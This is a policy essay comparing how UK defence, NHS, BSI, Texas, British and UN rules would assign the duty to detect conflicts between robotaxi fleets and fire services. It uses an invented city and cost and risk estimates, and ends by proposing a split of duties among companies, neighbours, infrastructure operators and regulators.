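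Under the guidance, if a team can't replace an assumption with evidence, people with direct knowledge of the subject should review and agree on it before the safety case report is ready. Keeping the assumptions in a separate list makes this easier. If a project goes ahead with known limits on safe use, the responsible official should consider who needs to know about them, how to enforce them and whether they might interact.

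Suppose the ministry ran both driverless taxis and a fire service on a large base. The taxi team's list might include the assumption that a stopped taxi endangers nobody, and a fire officer reviewing it could object. If the team didn't think to ask a fire officer, the official responsible for the whole base could still find the conflict when comparing the two safety cases.

To reject the objection, the team would have to justify going against expert advice, and if it kept receiving the same advice, a more senior safety official would have to endorse the decision. San Francisco's fire officers sent their reports up their own chain of command, but no such rule required the taxi companies to answer them. If a dispute is hard to resolve, a defence project can ask the defence safety regulator to help arrange arbitration. The regulator's sanctions range from a report requiring corrective action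 to withdrawing the approval needed to operate the equipment.

Having someone in charge doesn't ensure that they look, however. The Nimrod, whose safety case missed the key dangers, was a military aircraft.

### Health: one case from the maker, another from the hospital

England's health service uses two standards to divide the duty between manufacturers of health software, which follow DCB0129, and the hospitals and other organisations that use it, which follow DCB0160. Each side must appoint a clinician as its safety officer, keep a hazard log and write its own safety case. The manufacturer gives its safety case to the hospital, whose staff must then work out what else could go wrong on their own wards.

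A program might calculate doses from a patient's weight and assume that the weight in the hospital's records is recent. The manufacturer can state this assumption but can't check it in every hospital. Each hospital can check its own records and, if they are often out of date, have nurses weigh patients before anyone uses the program.

This division of work suits a product that somebody chooses to install. The hospital has a reason to read the manufacturer's assumptions, because its own safety case depends on them. The standards have legal backing under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 but contain no scale of fines, so enforcement depends largely on hospitals refusing software without a safety case.

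A fire service doesn't choose the taxis on its streets. The nearest equivalent to the hospital would be the city, which could write a safety case for the taxis' use of its streets but would need the power to turn them away. The health standards also cover gaps between two hospitals in less detail. If the hospitals exchange records, each could have a good safety case and still misunderstand the other's records.

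### A security code that includes the neighbours

BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), known as PAS 11281, deals with security weaknesses that could make connected vehicles unsafe. It covers roadside equipment, digital services and repair facilities as well as the vehicles. Robert Stroud, one of its authors, notes in the slides *PAS 11281* that ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, does not cover this wider ecosystem.

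Under the code's last clause, an organisation should assess and manage the risks to the wider ecosystem and to society if its products fail or someone compromises them. One of BSI's examples is a widespread failure that reduces the road network's capacity and disrupts many other activities, which is close to what the power cut did in the invented city. An organisation should also tell others when it learns of a weakness in their products, and help others manage the security risks that its own products create. Bloomfield and colleagues call this the "good cyber citizen" approach.

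The taxi company would therefore have to consider its neighbours, but mainly how a failure or an attack could affect them. The code would clearly apply if a criminal stopped 400 taxis at once. If the taxis stopped because their designers had programmed them to, they would block the fire engine just the same, but the company could argue that nothing had failed.

The code is also voluntary. A company that claims to follow it should be able to justify any departures, but BSI can't fine anyone. In 2019 Bloomfield, who had helped write the code, and colleagues expected industry to find it challenging and saw a need for advice on adopting parts of it. The code has a little indirect legal weight, because a proposed guide to interpreting UN Regulation 155, the vehicle cybersecurity rule, lists it among the documents manufacturers may use.

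The 2026 revision of BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* still covers risks that look minor until people consider how systems depend on one another. But its scope excludes the security of the networks used to communicate with vehicles, including the one the taxi company's remote staff would depend on.

### Texas: a plan for firefighters, but no duty to ask them

Texas places a narrow form of this duty on the newcomer. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) requires a company to have state authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. Each day of operating without it is a separate criminal offence. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) began enforcement in 2026 and opened a public complaint process, according to its *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

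To get authorisation, a company must state in writing, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. It doesn't have to submit a safety case. If the application is complete, the department must approve it, and the authorisation has no expiry date. The statute defines a minimal risk condition as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a collision, so a taxi stopped in front of a fire engine could qualify.

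EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) connects the new rules with robotaxis that blocked emergency crews. The statute requires each company to give the state's public safety department a plan explaining how emergency crews can contact a specialist at the company, move or tow a vehicle, and tell whether it is driving itself. The department's web page, *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Texas DPS, 2026), lists 18 such plans, including ones for Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. But the statute doesn't require companies to ask firefighters what they need.

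While Texas was writing its detailed rules, Austin and Dallas asked the state to require more of companies. TxDMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) records the requests and the replies. Austin wanted companies to train with local crews before launch and to provide a 24-hour contact who could help keep automated vehicles out of an area during an emergency. It also wanted the rules to specify what companies must report to cities, such as fleet size and operating conditions. Dallas wanted proof that companies had coordinated with local stakeholders. The department replied that it had no authority to require any of this. The cities can't impose these requirements themselves, because the statute bars them from regulating automated vehicles.

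Some cooperation happens anyway. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute's state-sponsored study, *Identification of Needs and Strategies for First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, led to a guide for emergency crews. Leh (2026) reports in *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* that Austin's crews had completed training on Tesla's new driverless taxi by the end of September.

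The department can restrict or suspend an authorisation only if a vehicle is in an unsafe condition and its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The company first gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it doesn't, it can ask the department to review the sanction, which may delay the sanction by up to 20 days. The company can then request a hearing, and the sanction lapses if the state doesn't hold one within 60 days of the department's final determination.

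The department can act faster over paperwork. It can demand an updated document within five days and suspend the authorisation immediately if the company doesn't send it. Companies must also report every vehicle they add, so in the invented city the department would see the fleet grow from 200 taxis to 4,000. But the department reads the statute as giving it power over individual vehicles, not fleets, and each taxi would stop no more often than before.

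### Britain and the UN

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government more of the work. The company behind an authorised driving system answers for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle has no driver, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Ministers must monitor how automated vehicles perform against published safety principles, and official inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them rather than assign blame. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

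The Act also creates permits for automated taxi and bus services. Before granting one, the national authority must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities that it thinks the service is likely to affect substantially. A service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. In the invented city, the national authority would therefore have to consult the fire service before permitting the taxis.

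The fire officers would still have to realise that they depend on clear streets. Their answer would also depend on the size of the fleet. The authority can attach conditions to a permit, so it could limit the fleet or require the company to respond to alerts. It would need to consult again if the company wanted more vehicles.

The UN regulation on automated driving focuses on the manufacturer. To get a vehicle type approved, the manufacturer must present a safety case and pass an audit of how it manages safety. It must then monitor its vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities. A conscientious manufacturer might discover the blocked fire engine this way, but the local fire service has no formal role in the process. The authority that approved the vehicle may be in another country, because countries that apply UN vehicle regulations accept one another's approvals.

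Applied to the taxis and the fire engine, the arrangements would divide the duty like this:

| Arrangement | Who must look for the fire service's assumption | Who must be told or consulted | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Whoever is responsible for the larger system | People with expert knowledge, then senior officials | The regulator can withdraw approval to operate |
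| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | The organisation that deploys the product | That organisation, by the manufacturer | It can refuse the product |
| PAS 11281 | Each organisation, for failures and attacks | Any organisation with an affected product | No penalty under the code |
| Texas | Nobody | Emergency crews, about the vehicle | The state can suspend authorisation if serious injury is likely or has happened |
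| Automated Vehicles Act | The authority that grants permits | Emergency services and traffic authorities | The authority can refuse or withdraw the permit |
| UN regulation | The manufacturer, within its own safety case | The authorities | They can withdraw approval |

Of the road arrangements, only the British permit requires someone to approach the fire service before launch. That duty is only to consult, and a hurried official could meet it by sending a letter and asking the wrong question.

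### Whose assumptions deserve protection?

Placing the duty on newcomers can mean treating whatever was there first as correct. If mobile companies had had to protect the old radio altimeters forever, altimeter makers would have had little reason to build models that could block strong signals. An incumbent could also state an extreme assumption to keep a newcomer out. If the fire service insisted that no taxi ever stop on its routes, no fleet could comply, even though delivery vans stop there every day.

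This is a good objection to making newcomers preserve every existing arrangement, but not to making them raise the problem. Suppose the taxi company could keep its cars off the engine's route for $400,000 a year, while the fire service could clear the route equally well by sending the taxis automatic alerts for $50,000 a year. A company that had to leave the fire service's methods unchanged would spend the $400,000, even though paying for the alerts would achieve the same result at an eighth of the cost.

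The American altimeter rules follow similar logic, because the companies that win the new frequencies pay for American operators' new equipment. This is less fair if the incumbent has ignored a known weakness for years, and a regulator might then reasonably split the cost between the two.

### A regulator that waits for an injury

Regulators tend to learn of problems after the public does. NHTSA's letter about emergency scenes came more than four years after the first report in San Francisco's file. A threshold based on injury lengthens the delay, because injuries are rare compared with the events that lead to them.

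When there are 4,000 taxis and no contract, an engine that makes ten runs a day meets a stopped taxi about once every ten days. If one blocked run in 50 leads to a death, the first death comes on average after 50 blocked runs, or about 500 days. Even then, investigators might not be able to show that the person would have lived if the engine had arrived sooner.

Under the Texas statute, much would depend on the word "likely". A 2% chance of death is alarming, but the company could argue that no single blocked run was likely to injure anyone. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), an information sheet for police, uses a looser test, whether a vehicle's operation "could result in" serious injury, which a 2% risk would meet more easily. If the two conflict, a court would presumably follow the statute.

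A regulator could act sooner if companies had to report every emergency vehicle their systems blocked. A fixed number of reports could trigger a review, and ten would take about 100 days to accumulate. Some reviews would find nothing wrong, but they would do less harm than waiting for a death. This remedy depends on companies sharing information.

### What the parties would have to share

MISRA suggests that organisations openly document their assumptions about one another, but calls this "an improbable aspiration" because the car industry is competitive and guards its intellectual property. Security is another obstacle, since a map of fire engine routes, combined with a description of what makes taxis stop, would be useful to an arsonist. BSI notes that safety engineers usually publicise a hazard so that others can respond, whereas security specialists tend to withhold a weakness until they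 have a solution.

These objections are strongest against publishing whole safety cases, which the fire service doesn't need. It needs to know how many taxis stop on its routes and for how long, which doesn't reveal how the software works. A city department could compare the two organisations' maps in confidence and give both the result, so they wouldn't have to exchange maps. In the invented city, the result would be that 3% of stops fall on the engine's route.

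PAS 11281 contains similar compromises. Companies can share design details under a confidentiality agreement, and they disclose a weakness only to the organisations it affects. The taxi company could tell the fire service about a problem the same day and tell the public after fixing it.

Bloomfield and colleagues argued in 2019 that sharing incident data in enough detail for independent analysis serves the common good. Companies might still object that rivals could estimate their business from the figures, or that the figures would look bad. The risk from rivals is a reason to limit who sees the data, but looking bad is a poor reason to keep it secret.

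Sharing doesn't move a taxi, though, as San Francisco's firefighters found.

### Splitting the duty

Each of the four candidates could do part of the job, but none can do all of it. The newcomer could be required to ask its neighbours what they rely on before launch, and again whenever its fleet grows by an agreed amount. The neighbours would have to answer and say how much disruption they can tolerate. The infrastructure operator could compare the answers and keep the maps confidential, and the regulator could settle disputes and limit the fleet if necessary.

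The rules would also have to cover failures to ask or reply. A taxi company that didn't ask the fire service couldn't launch. If it asked but got no reply within, say, 60 days, it could start with 200 taxis, few enough that they would rarely block a fire engine on an ordinary day. It would still need a plan for power cuts, because if a power cut stopped 20 of those taxis, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one was on the engine's route.
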